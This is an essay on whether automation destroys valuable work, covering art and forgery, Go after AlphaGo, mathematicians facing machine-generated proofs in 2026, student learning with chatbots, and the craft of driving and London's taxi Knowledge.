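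Parmer also claims that the most meaningful work cannot be automated. He argues that one can automate a procedure only if its steps are defined, and that the steps of open-ended work can always be redefined. This is wrong as a claim about what machines can produce. Nobody defined AlphaGo's steps, and its play surprised both professionals and its designers. Go has a fixed test of success, which is winning, but language and image models often work without one. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), a paper on whether creativity requires intention, describes them as producing novel and valuable things almost independently, in ways that neither programmers nor users intended. A user can now ask a model to write a story, criticise it by standards the model chooses, and start again with different aims. The model can do this without predefined steps, though the standards it chooses may be poor.

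Parmer could also interpret the claim as he does for nursing. Robot nurses would not really care about anyone, so if they replaced human nurses, nobody would be doing the caring, even if the patients did well. In this sense, painting may be impossible to automate too, because a machine that produces pictures is not trying to see better or to say something. This version of the claim is more plausible, but it does not protect painters, because a client who wants a picture will buy one whether or not the machine is "really" painting. Parmer partly concedes this when he says that the real threat to meaningful work is political and economic.

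### Art as a performance

The internal goods of making art go to the artist, so they give an audience no reason to care who made a work. A listener can love a symphony without wondering whether it was fulfilling to write. The best-known argument that an audience should care who made a work comes from the philosopher Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979), which tries to explain what is wrong with forgery.

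Dutton imagines two friends, Smith and Jones, who have just heard a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. Smith is dazzled by the pianist's speed and accuracy. Jones then tells him that the pianist recorded the music at practice tempo and the engineers sped it up. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the recording sounds the same as before.

The writer Arthur Koestler thought that people who react like Smith are confused or snobbish, because he considered a picture's origin extraneous information. Han van Meegeren's forgeries are a good example for his view. In 1937, a leading authority declared van Meegeren's *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* to be Vermeer's masterpiece. The truth came out only because another of his fakes had reached Hermann Göring. On trial for selling a Dutch national treasure to the enemy, van Meegeren confessed that he had made that painting himself.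 Koestler would see no reason why *Emmaus*, if it moved people before the confession, should not move them afterwards.

Dutton replies that a work of art is the end product of a performance, even when the performance is long over and nobody saw it. To judge the work, one has to know roughly what the artist did and within what limits. His example is the Virgin's clothes in fifteenth-century Italian painting. Convention required a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard to harmonise, and painters found different ways to do it. One toned the cloak down with grey, and another hid the robe underneath it. A viewer who doesn't know the convention may still like the way a pale pink robe sets off a grey-blue cloak, but won't recognise the colours as a solution to this problem.

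Dutton makes the same point with an object that people take for a carving until they learn that it formed naturally. They can still call it jagged or graceful, but it no longer makes sense to call it witty. He objects to the speeded-up Liszt and the false Vermeer because both misrepresent an achievement.

By this standard, passing off a machine's picture as one's own painting is like what the record company did to Smith, while selling it openly as a machine's picture is not. Dutton expected audiences to adapt to new techniques. He imagined listeners one day praising a label's "tempo-engineering", and said he would not oppose it. His argument supports honest labelling much better than it supports keeping machines out of art.

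A picture labelled as AI-made may still offer little to admire. Kendall Walton, commenting on an early draft, remarked that if an omnipotent God made the Grand Canyon, it would hardly be an achievement, because "the result is too easy to be impressive." An image model, though far less powerful, can produce a finished picture in seconds. Its engineers deserve admiration, but their work lies behind every picture the model makes, so it is no reason to admire one picture more than another.

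One way to settle the dispute with Koestler is to distinguish a work's aesthetic value from its overall value as art. Hyde argues that philosophers have stretched "aesthetic value" to cover everything good about an artwork, and would restrict it again to what follows from the work's aesthetic properties. Koestler could then be right that the false Vermeer is as beautiful as ever, and Dutton right that it is worth less as a work of art. But even people who care only about beauty have some reason to worry about fakes. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, argues that undetected forgeries distort the audience's understanding, because people learn to see from works they believe to be genuine. Van Meegeren's career supports her argument. Dutton notes that each fake the experts accepted helped to authenticate the next, until they were accepting pictures that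 now look dreadful. Unlabelled machine pictures in the style of a living painter could have the same effect.

Dutton's weakest claim is that the concept of art includes reference to a human origin. A person who wants something cheerful for the hallway can reply that she was not looking for art in that sense. His account also separates art from driving less sharply than one might expect. Good drivers solve problems within limits too, and spectators at a rally admire them for it, whereas a taxi passenger has not come to watch. On Dutton's view, then, much depends on whether the recipient is paying attention to the work as something a person did.

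### Ten thousand choices

The best-known recent argument on the audience's side is from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) proposes that art results from making many choices. A writer chooses nearly every word, so a story of ten thousand words takes about ten thousand choices, whereas a prompt of a hundred words takes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which makes the result bland, or by imitating one of them, which makes it derivative.

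Chiang does not think the big decisions matter more than the small ones. He says that people often offer novelists a great idea for a book in return for half the proceeds, as though writing the sentences were a chore. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), a study in which contemporary artists assessed ChatGPT's imitations of their own work, the Romanian artist Ion Grigorescu similarly complained that the model had missed his decision to leave his painting visually unfinished. It reproduced this quality in the bed cover but filled in everything else. Artists are not neutral judges of imitations of their own work, and their ratings varied widely, but Grigorescu's complaint identified a specific artistic decision.

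The journalist Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, answered by listing artists who gave up choices. Dadaists dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they fell, Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Vera Molnar let simple algorithms place her lines and colours. The French art establishment ridiculed the Impressionists because their canvases took less labour than academic ones. Appropriation art, in which artists present copies of other people's work as their own, is an even harder case for Chiang. Irvin (2005), in *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, argues that these artists are still authors because they bear ultimate responsibility for what they are trying to do, whereas the nature of forgery sets a forger's main aims. If she is right, one large choice can be enough to make someone an author.

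The number of choices involved also fails to distinguish art from driving. A taxi driver who makes one small decision every three seconds, such as whether to brake, ease off or let a cyclist through, makes ten thousand in a little over eight hours, about one shift. Chiang would presumably say that these choices express nothing, which is a better argument than how many there are.

Chiang and Wong agree more than their titles suggest. Chiang accepts that the film director Bennett Miller made art with an image generator. Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images and exhibited twenty. Wong does not claim that a picture is art just because a model generated it. They disagree mainly about how often people will use these programs as Miller did. Chiang thinks companies have no reason to sell a tool that takes months of work, and in an interview for the Center for Digital Humanities' *The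 Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he still found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work.

Some of Chiang's claims have held up poorly. In 2024 he called language models' fiction "terrible", though he said it might improve. Creative writing students have since preferred machine-written passages to human ones in a comparison of literary imitations. The critic Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, had already objected that the weakness of AI poetry was a mystery rather than an inherent limit of the technology.

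Chiang also argues that a novel or painting, whatever its quality, is an act of communication between two people, and that a program has nothing to communicate because it wants nothing. His example is a Google advertisement, shown during the Paris Olympics, in which a father uses a chatbot to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Viewers hated the advertisement, and Google withdrew it. Nobody expects a child's letter to be well written, and hers would probably have resembled thousands of others, but it matters because she means it. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) similarly argues that models have no artistic intention or inner life, so the feeling in their work is false.

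This also answers the complaint in *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either*, a reply on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective. Apologies are among the least original uses of language, but an apology is still worth having from the person who owes it. However, the argument isn't particularly about art. It applies to apologies and fan letters but not to pictures that nobody looks at as messages. It also allows people to communicate with words they did not write. As Chiang says, we send shop-bought greeting cards without shame, though it would feel dishonest to copy out the verse as if it were our own. Dutton reaches a similar conclusion about the piano recording.

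### What happened to chess and Go

Much of the argument about makers seems weak because a machine cannot stop anybody from painting. Chess is the usual evidence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and any phone can now beat his successors, yet people play as keenly as ever. Tournaments ban computer help because players are meant to find the moves themselves.

Chess is evidence that an activity can survive when machines do it better, but it is weaker evidence about paid work. Most chess players never earned anything from the game, so they had no income to lose. Professionals kept theirs because sponsors and spectators pay for a contest between people, or in Dutton's terms, a performance, which a computer cannot supply. An illustrator's client usually pays for a picture and never sees her draw it, so the client could stop paying her even though she can still draw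 for its own sake.

Lee Sedol's story is more troubling. Lee, who had won 18 world titles, lost to AlphaGo four games to one in March 2016. When he retired in November 2019, he said that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the world's best player. Danaher and Nyholm open their case for achievement gaps with his story.

Lee, who calls himself the first person to lose his job to AI, gave a fuller account in a Korean newspaper interview, *A Life in Go Shaken by AlphaGo* (Yeon, 2026). He said he had learned Go as an art, and that art should have no right answers, but that players using AI were in effect studying from an answer key. He had hoped to advance the game and inspire others by showing them a way forward, and he could not see how to do that while trying to understand and keep up with a machine.

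Lee says he lost a part in deciding how people should play Go, although he could have stayed in the professional game and nothing stopped him from playing. That role is very close to what Parmer thinks makes work inexhaustibly meaningful, and to the last part of MacIntyre's definition, in which practitioners extend the idea of what is worth doing. Parmer expects work of this kind to be safe from automation in principle, but Lee's experience suggests that a machine can take over the part that mattered most to a practitioner even when he can keep his job and continue playing.

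This is only one man's experience, and he retired at 36, an age when many Go professionals are past their best. Others drew a different lesson. In a lecture reported by Seoul Shinmun, Lee (2026) said that AI has widened the gap between the top players and the rest because the top players use it so well. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a series against the Go program KataGo in July 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026). But Shin told Kim (2026), in *Not Beating AI but Narrowing the Gap*, that he had not beaten AI, though he was convinced he had narrowed the gap somewhat. He seems to have treated the answer key as something to study and question. Lee told Yeon that he would of course play AlphaGo again, though he regrets knowing so little about AI at the time and not preparing better.

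Art may be safer than Go in this respect, because nothing can show that a style of painting is wrong in the way a Go program can show that a move loses. A painter who admires a machine's picture can still decide that she doesn't want to paint like that.

People also have a reason besides pay to care about the occupation. In *What is Meaningful Work?*, Caleb Althorpe argues that meaningful work requires skill and freedom, but also that workers contribute something to others and have a say in how, and to whom. Someone who spends her days making intricate mind maps that nobody will ever look at has complex work, but few people would call it meaningful. An illustrator who loses her clients and keeps drawing at home does work as complex as before, but she may have lost the people who needed her drawings, as Hurka's doctor would lose her patients in a world where pressing a button cured disease.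 Friends who want portraits can make up for some of this loss, but they are unlikely to want forty a year.

### Illustration and stock music

The claim about audiences is hardest to defend for commercial art. Someone making a training video searches a stock music library by mood, tempo and length for ninety seconds of something hopeful that won't drown out the narrator. She doesn't know who composed the track, and her viewers will barely notice it. Nobody is listening for an achievement or a message, so neither Dutton nor Chiang gives her a reason to pay a composer if a machine's track fits as well. She is in much the same position as the taxi passenger. Chiang makes a similar point about prose, some of which "simply needs to exist".

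The composer's position is harder to describe. He may enjoy the work and take pride in it, and composing is clearly a practice. But whoever wrote his brief has already made many of the interesting decisions by fixing the mood, tempo and length. Parmer says that when people work to goals others have fully specified, somebody had displaced them before any machine did. The same is true of an illustrator who has to match a house style down to the palette. Some commercial artists have far more freedom and would lose more if their work were automated.

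As one way to keep people involved, Danaher and Nyholm imagine a furniture factory where machines make the tables and chairs and workers finish each one with carvings of their own design. Buyers might pay extra for the carvings, and an advertiser might for a recognisable illustrator, but probably no one would pay extra for hold music finished by a person.

Even if the buyers of such work lose nothing, other people may. The political scientist Daniel Mügge argues in *AI Is Threatening More Than Just Creative Jobs* (Social Europe, 2024) that website illustrations and radio jingles pay for much of the art that people do value for itself. The same person draws for a magazine during the week and makes pictures for friends at the weekend, or teaches guitar to get by while writing songs. He adds that today's Grammy winners probably funded their early careers with routine jobs. MacIntyre made a related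 point when he wrote that practices cannot last long without institutions, which have to concern themselves with money.

Mügge offers no figures, and the effect could be small if most artists already live on teaching or unrelated work. Cheap machine-made music could also help some artists, such as a film-maker who could never afford a composer. But if he is right, a buyer who is content with a machine's jingle also reduces the money available for songs that she would want a person to write. No single purchase makes much difference, so she has little reason to consider this.

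## Scholarship, where the result and the understanding both count

A patient with a resistant infection is much like a taxi passenger. She wants a drug that works and doesn't care whether a chemist or a machine discovered it. The chemist who has spent ten years looking for that drug may care, and so may the students he was teaching to do such research. Scholars want results, but they also want to understand them, get credit for them, and train people to carry on the subject.

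Research therefore fits neither side of the usual contrast. Mathematics is the clearest example, because few people need a theorem the way a patient needs a drug, and because in the autumn of 2026 machines began proving famous theorems faster than anyone could read the proofs.

### Thurston's argument

The geometer William Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted their colleagues to keep speculation separate from proof and had complained that he never fully published the proof of one of his best-known results. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget he was defending his own work.

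His first example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computation far too long to check by hand, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought few of them doubted the theorem. They wanted to understand why it was true, which the computation did not show. He probably underrates the doubters, since some critics did ask whether anyone could trust the program. But mathematicians kept looking for a proof that explains the theorem even after a more reliable program had confirmed it.

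Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it, though he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which were so hard to learn from that they kept newcomers out, and the shortage of credit left for anyone else. He had supposed that people wanted answers, but he concluded that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding."

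When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he took a different approach. He sent notes explaining his ways of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to state or publish everything he could prove, so that others could find some of it themselves. This field thrived. Thurston had tried both approaches, but two fields and one mathematician are limited evidence, and the second subject may simply have been richer.

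Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they wrote that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about inferring other people's needs from his own experience. He might manage with informal hints where an ordinary mathematician needs the whole proof.

On Thurston's account, mathematics produces understanding, so a machine that explained its theorems well would be contributing to the same product. He also writes about the joy of doing mathematics, but his argument is not about process value. Understanding is an unusual product because it has to end up in somebody's head. A colleague or a machine can explain a proof to a student but can't understand it for her. How far a machine can replace mathematicians therefore depends partly on whether people can get the same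 understanding from reading a proof as from finding one.

### When people need only the result

Thurston also accepted that people sometimes want a result "so that they can quote it and rely on it", without learning the proof. Reliability matters most to Thomas Hales, who proved how to stack spheres as densely as possible. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he values mathematics for its consistency and its dependable support of "science and civilization". An unreadable proof can provide that support. For example, number theorists have published many theorems that assume a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis. A correct proof of that hypothesis would establish them all at once, even if nobody could follow the argument.

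The case for taking the result is much stronger in medicine. Suppose a machine could identify a treatment that would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, but a laboratory kept it switched off for eighteen months so that its researchers could find the treatment themselves. They would understand the treatment better and deserve the credit, but about 7,500 people would have died in the meantime. Hardly anyone would defend the laboratory. Thurston's restraint was harmless because no lives depended on a theorem about three-dimensional spaces.

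Delay would also keep people from knowledge they could have had sooner. In Huxiu's Chinese account of interviews with physicists (2026), Suvrat Raju says that if someone told physicists what dark matter is, they could only welcome the answer and could hardly complain that it came too early.

These costs shrink as results get further from any use. One of the AI results of October 2026 was a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly in processing sound and images. The old running time grew as *n* log *n*, and nobody had beaten it since the 1960s. In the new one, the exponent on the logarithm is about 0.9999999999999 instead of 1. Ignoring constant factors, the improvement for a list of 10⁸⁰ numbers, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would be

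(log₂ 10⁸⁰)^(10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.0000000000006

or less than one part in a trillion. No engineer would notice if this result had arrived ten years later. It matters because it shows that a limit many people believed in was not there, and most of its value lies in understanding why.

Even someone who cares only about results has to consider later ones. Thurston believed that work in neighbouring fields would have gone much faster if people had not abandoned foliations, so proving his theorems so quickly may have delayed others. This was a good reason for restraint while only people could do the later work, but it is weaker if machines can do it too.

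### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that an internal model had produced, with its name as the only author. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history. The papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient program is likely to beat the standard approximations even slightly. The papers also proved that randomness adds nothing to what a computer can do with very little memory.

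Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She texted him that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and that nobody could get through it without an AI's help. It named earlier results without explaining how they could apply, and its central construction was "some alien craziness". Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human.

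Still, people had some reason to believe the proofs. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains what such a check can miss. Two lines of code in the post look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement in the code is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A reader therefore has to check that the code states the right theorem. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem at all. Buzzard had no reason to expect that the others would fail, but nobody had yet looked at many of them.

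The sharpest test of Thurston's view came on 20 November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had written with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. As Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its library had certified it. Some used Breitner's checker, which he says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) he had just created and formally proved correct. Experts had written the statement of the hypothesis into Lean's library years earlier, so this time there was little doubt that the code stated the right theorem.

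Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Mathematicians had excellent reasons to believe the proof, but as far as anyone knew, nobody fully understood it. Benjamin Friedman had described a similar position a week earlier in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

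Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider to mathematics, calls the gap an "understanding debt". Mathematicians started to close it at once. By 25 November there was a version of 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original. Someone wrote a 265-page guide for human readers, though it assumes without proof thirteen hypotheses behind the central inequality. Three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration with a readable proof as one of its goals. People would have had no reason to do any of this if they had only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

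*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Mathematicians would then have had the answer but none of the ideas that made Wiles's proof important. They could probably have learned those ideas by taking the machine's proof apart, as people are now doing with the Riemann Hypothesis, though that would have been a strange way to learn them.

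Physicists had a similar but milder experience that autumn. Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When the organisers asked it where it had gone wrong on the rest, it found subtle mistakes in the human answers. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, puts the final score at 49 out of 50, at less than $3 per correct answer, and Raju slept badly for a couple of nights.

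OpenAI also proved in October that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A panel that included the Nobel laureate David Gross accepted the 1,147-page proof. Most physicists were indifferent because they had taken the conclusion for granted for decades. Andreas Karch, a physicist in Texas, said that nobody in his field cared. To physicists, a proof of something everyone already believes is valuable mainly for what it teaches them.

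### Discovery, understanding and careers

Moshkovitz can no longer be the first person to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, however clearly somebody explains the machine's proof. She has some consolation, since she had always thought the conjecture true when many colleagues doubted it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) had described a "complicated mix of feelings" that August, after OpenAI's model settled a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

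People can still discover things about a problem that a machine has solved. Moshkovitz suspects that the conjecture has a more natural proof, and she could yet find it. When an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine. Thurston counted rediscovering old mathematics among the joys of the subject. But these opportunities may not last long. Anyone close to proving Valiant's conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation, lost the chance to be first when Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released its own later that day, as Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

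Physicists disagree about how much discovery is worth. Some were asked whether they would accept the end of human physics in return for a theory of quantum gravity. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard said he would, though he joked that it would be selling one's soul to the devil. Juan Maldacena thought it unimportant who creates knowledge as long as people can still understand it, which is close to Thurston's view. Daniel Harlow of MIT would refuse. He said he probably wouldn't even look at the theory, and would find a bar where he could play the piano. Yet Harlow was not sad about handing over calculation, so he evidently wouldn't miss every part of a physicist's work. Georgescu (2026) partly agrees with him, arguing in *The Invariants of Physics Research* that the pursuit of understanding matters as much as its outcomes.

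A readable machine proof can restore the lost understanding, and if one arrives soon, the loss is only a delay. But somebody still has to read the proof. Aaronson compared the mass of new papers to an endless buffet, where even the best food is no use beyond what people can digest. Reading is also slow, even when the text is written to be understood, as Thurston's notes were. Participants in seminars that worked through them told him that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, and that a single section had taken three weeks.

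A machine proof that people can read doesn't help mathematicians' careers, and could hurt them by removing one of the jobs they had left, explaining proofs. Explaining somebody else's theorem has never earned much credit. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia, recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of his last slide. He hoped a younger colleague would write it up, but later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone's incentive to do so. A machine that announces hundreds of theorems has the same effect on a larger scale. Departments could change this by rewarding people who explain proofs, as Thurston wanted, but that would help only as long as people explain them better than machines do.

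The shortage of credit hurts people starting out the most. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the October papers. In it, Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have an incentive to spend years refining their craft. Nicholas Williams wrote that the end goal must always be human understanding, but that it felt sad for those who like to solve problems. Raju has stopped taking doctoral students until he can see what they would face.

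Credit matters to the people whose ideas a machine draws on, even though the machine has no use for it. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The solutions also drew on a paper in which he and Sabine Braun had used the trick, and on Hannah Alpert's extension of that paper. He was stunned, and took it as a reason for mathematicians to expand their view of what they do. Henry Wilton, who was angrier, argued that by refusing to name authors, OpenAI implied that mathematics was no longer a human endeavour. He also argued that its models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians gave away.

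The panel that accepted the Yang–Mills proof made a narrower complaint. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues (2026) objected that the earlier human work the proof rests on had not received proper credit. This objection is performance-based, because better citations would answer it. Wilton's objection is partly one of principle, because naming OpenAI's staff and citing every source would not make the reasoning the staff's own.

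### A student essay and a literature review

A history teacher sets an essay on the causes of the First World War so that her students practise finding evidence and working out an argument, and so that she can see how well they do it. She does not need the essays themselves, which she will read once and most of the students will never look at again. A student who hands in a machine's essay gives her a text nobody needs and a false impression of his ability.

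A student may not value writing for itself, and may well hate it. Most students write to learn a skill, much as some people run for their health. If they could learn to argue just as well another way, schools could drop the essay and lose little.

A health ministry that commissions a review of the research on a vaccine is asking for almost the same work. The reviewer reads what others have written, weighs it and sums it up. But the ministry will base a decision on the review, so it needs the text to be complete and correct in time for the meeting. If a machine's review were more accurate, insisting on a human reviewer would protect patients less well. The ministry might still want an official who understood the review well enough to answer questions about it, but the official could learn that by reading, without spending a month writing the review.

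A doctoral student's literature review provides references, which her supervisor may want, and teaches her the field, which she needs to learn. A machine can supply only the references.

Experimental evidence supports the distinction between getting an answer and learning to find one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students who practised unaided, but 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. They scored 127% higher than the unaided students in practice and about the same in the exam.

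*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, studied essay writing. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people who had used ChatGPT could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of the 18 who wrote unaided. This is weaker evidence than the exam results, because the groups were small and a person can forget a sentence and still have learned something. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who just had it write the code.

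Machines can also teach well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) tested 194 physics students at Harvard with a tutor that their instructors had designed to lead them through problems step by step. The students learned about twice as much as in a good class, and in less time. Together, the studies suggest that a machine's explanation can produce understanding if the learner still does much of the thinking. A readable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis should therefore help people who work through it, but do little for those who ask for a summary.

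This matters for training researchers, because many of their first projects resemble the essay more than the ministry's review. In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a real calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student, when students at Harvard often begin research on well-defined problems. Karch told Kagan-Kans that students who do enough mechanical problems eventually grasp the ideas behind them, and that he doesn't see how anybody could skip that stage. Until recently, the same few months of work gave the supervisor a result and the student practice. A supervisor who wants only the result can now get it from a machine, and has to decide whether the practice is worth funding for its own sake.

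## The view that driving is a craft

Long-haul truckers, like doctoral students, spend years learning something that a machine can now do, but few people ask whether the truckers' skill is worth keeping for its own sake. Some experts have suggested that it isn't. They described driving jobs as "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy" and thought that losing them could be a good thing if drivers had other opportunities (reported in Pettigrew, Fritschi and Norman, 2018).

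For *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles* (2022), Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues interviewed four truckers and five Uber or Lyft drivers in the United States between December 2019 and March 2020. All had at least two years of paid driving experience. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and the drivers could talk about whatever they thought important. All nine said they enjoyed the work, and none agreed that their jobs were unsatisfying and should disappear. The truckers thought it would be bad if machines eliminated their jobs.

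Nine volunteers who answered a flyer can't show how common this attitude is. The researchers point out that six interviews usually turn up about 80% of the themes in a subject. That suggests they heard most of what drivers say, but it doesn't show how many drivers hold each view. Even if a quarter of all drivers disliked the job, nine drivers picked at random would all like it about one time in thirteen (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.075).

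The drivers' satisfaction also depended on their circumstances. The Uber and Lyft drivers stressed the money, which supplemented their other income. One of them said that driving for Uber full-time, at an older age and with no other income, would be an "unimaginable hell". He enjoyed driving in his own circumstances, probably partly because he could stop.

Morton and colleagues had heard almost the opposite in Britain in 2019, where professional drivers called their work "boring, deskilled, undervalued and unappreciated". Two of those complaints are about how other people treat drivers, and "deskilled" implies that the work used to take more skill.

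### Skill and self-government

Matthew Crawford, a philosopher who has also worked as a motorcycle mechanic, defends the skill of driving in *Why We Drive* (2020). Front Porch Republic's *Cultivating the Skills that Freedom Requires in Matthew Crawford’s Why We Drive* (2020) quotes him describing driverless cars as part of a wider change in which "the demands of competence" give way to promises of safety and convenience.

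As Daramus (2021) summarises Crawford's argument in *Book Review*, driving takes skill and judgement because drivers have to balance prudence against risk and work out their own freedom through give-and-take with other road users. Crawford connects this self-government on the road with political self-government. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he thinks people who control their own cars with skill and responsibility exercise a disposition they also need as citizens when they decide what kind of transport system to live with.

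The philosopher John Gray (2020) sides with Crawford, though he accepts that machines may reduce deaths. He argues that driving loses any significance it had for drivers once their agency is no longer needed, and that the same change across the rest of life would leave people with less that matters to them.

The first part of the argument is convincing for some driving. Crossing a mountain pass in sleet is difficult, and a driver who does it well has reason to be proud. But commuters spend much more time crawling along ring roads at 5 mph, which is neither difficult nor a reason for pride. The second part is harder to believe, since plenty of people who have never held a driving licence govern themselves well.

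Crawford's critics also ask whose freedom he has in mind. The Kirk Center's review, *Why We Drive*, praises his attack on the self-driving industry but says he seems to be writing for fellow car lovers and not for cyclists, pedestrians or people without cars. The objection is serious because a cyclist has to live with each driver's balance of prudence and risk but has no say in it.

### Truckers and their logbooks

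Truck drivers are a better test of Crawford's view than hobbyists, because they have already lost some freedom to use their own judgement. *Data Driven* (Levy, 2022) describes long-haul truckers as having long valued their day-to-day independence and built a strong occupational identity on it. Since 2019, a federal rule has required most of them to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and tracks their hours. The legal limits on those hours stayed the same, but truckers could no longer adjust a paper record when a limit made no sense to them.

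Carriers and regulators praised electronic logging devices, but most truckers hated them, according to Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* (2023). The truckers whom Dubljević and colleagues interviewed were also frustrated with them. The Wall Street Journal's *‘Data Driven’ Review* gives an example from Levy's research: a trucker may decide the weather is too rough to drive in, but a distant dispatcher, with the trucker's data on one screen and the Weather Channel on another, may order him onto the road anyway. Levy writes that the rule treated drivers "as untrustworthy liars who needed to be better policed", when they were professionals coping with conflicting demands.

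Truckers' independence put other road users at risk of being killed by exhausted drivers. The US Department of Transportation expected electronic logging devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year, and many people would think that worth some loss of independence. Levy denies that the devices have made the roads safer, and if she is right, truckers gave up that independence for nothing.

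Trucking was getting worse as a job before the devices arrived. Phenomenal World (2022), discussing Levy's book, traces the decline of a respected, skilled and well-paid job to deregulation and attacks on unions since the 1970s. A self-driving truck would therefore replace a job that has already lost much of what truckers valued in it. This weakens the case for saving the job as it is now, but it also makes drivers' present dissatisfaction poor evidence that driving could never be good work.

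### The Knowledge

London has treated taxi driving as a skilled trade since 1865, when it introduced the examination known as the Knowledge. To drive a black cab across the city, candidates must learn 320 routes, 6,000 points of interest such as theatres and pubs, and the streets within six miles of Charing Cross. They then take a series of examinations called appearances. Transport for London (TfL, 2025) reports that candidates took three years on average in 2025, down from more than five in 2020. It also cites University College London research in which drivers who had mastered the city developed a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

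TfL received 742 applications in the first eleven months of 2025, up from 440 in 2022. But around 70% of those who start do not finish, according to the mayor in TaxiPoint's *Around 70% of students training to become taxi drivers fail to complete*. At that rate, about 220 of the 742 would qualify. London had 15,978 licensed taxi drivers in April 2026, and the number was still falling, according to TaxiPoint's *London taxi driver numbers fall further despite rise in new applicants* (2026). If each worked for thirty years, the trade would need more than 500 new drivers a year to stay the same size.

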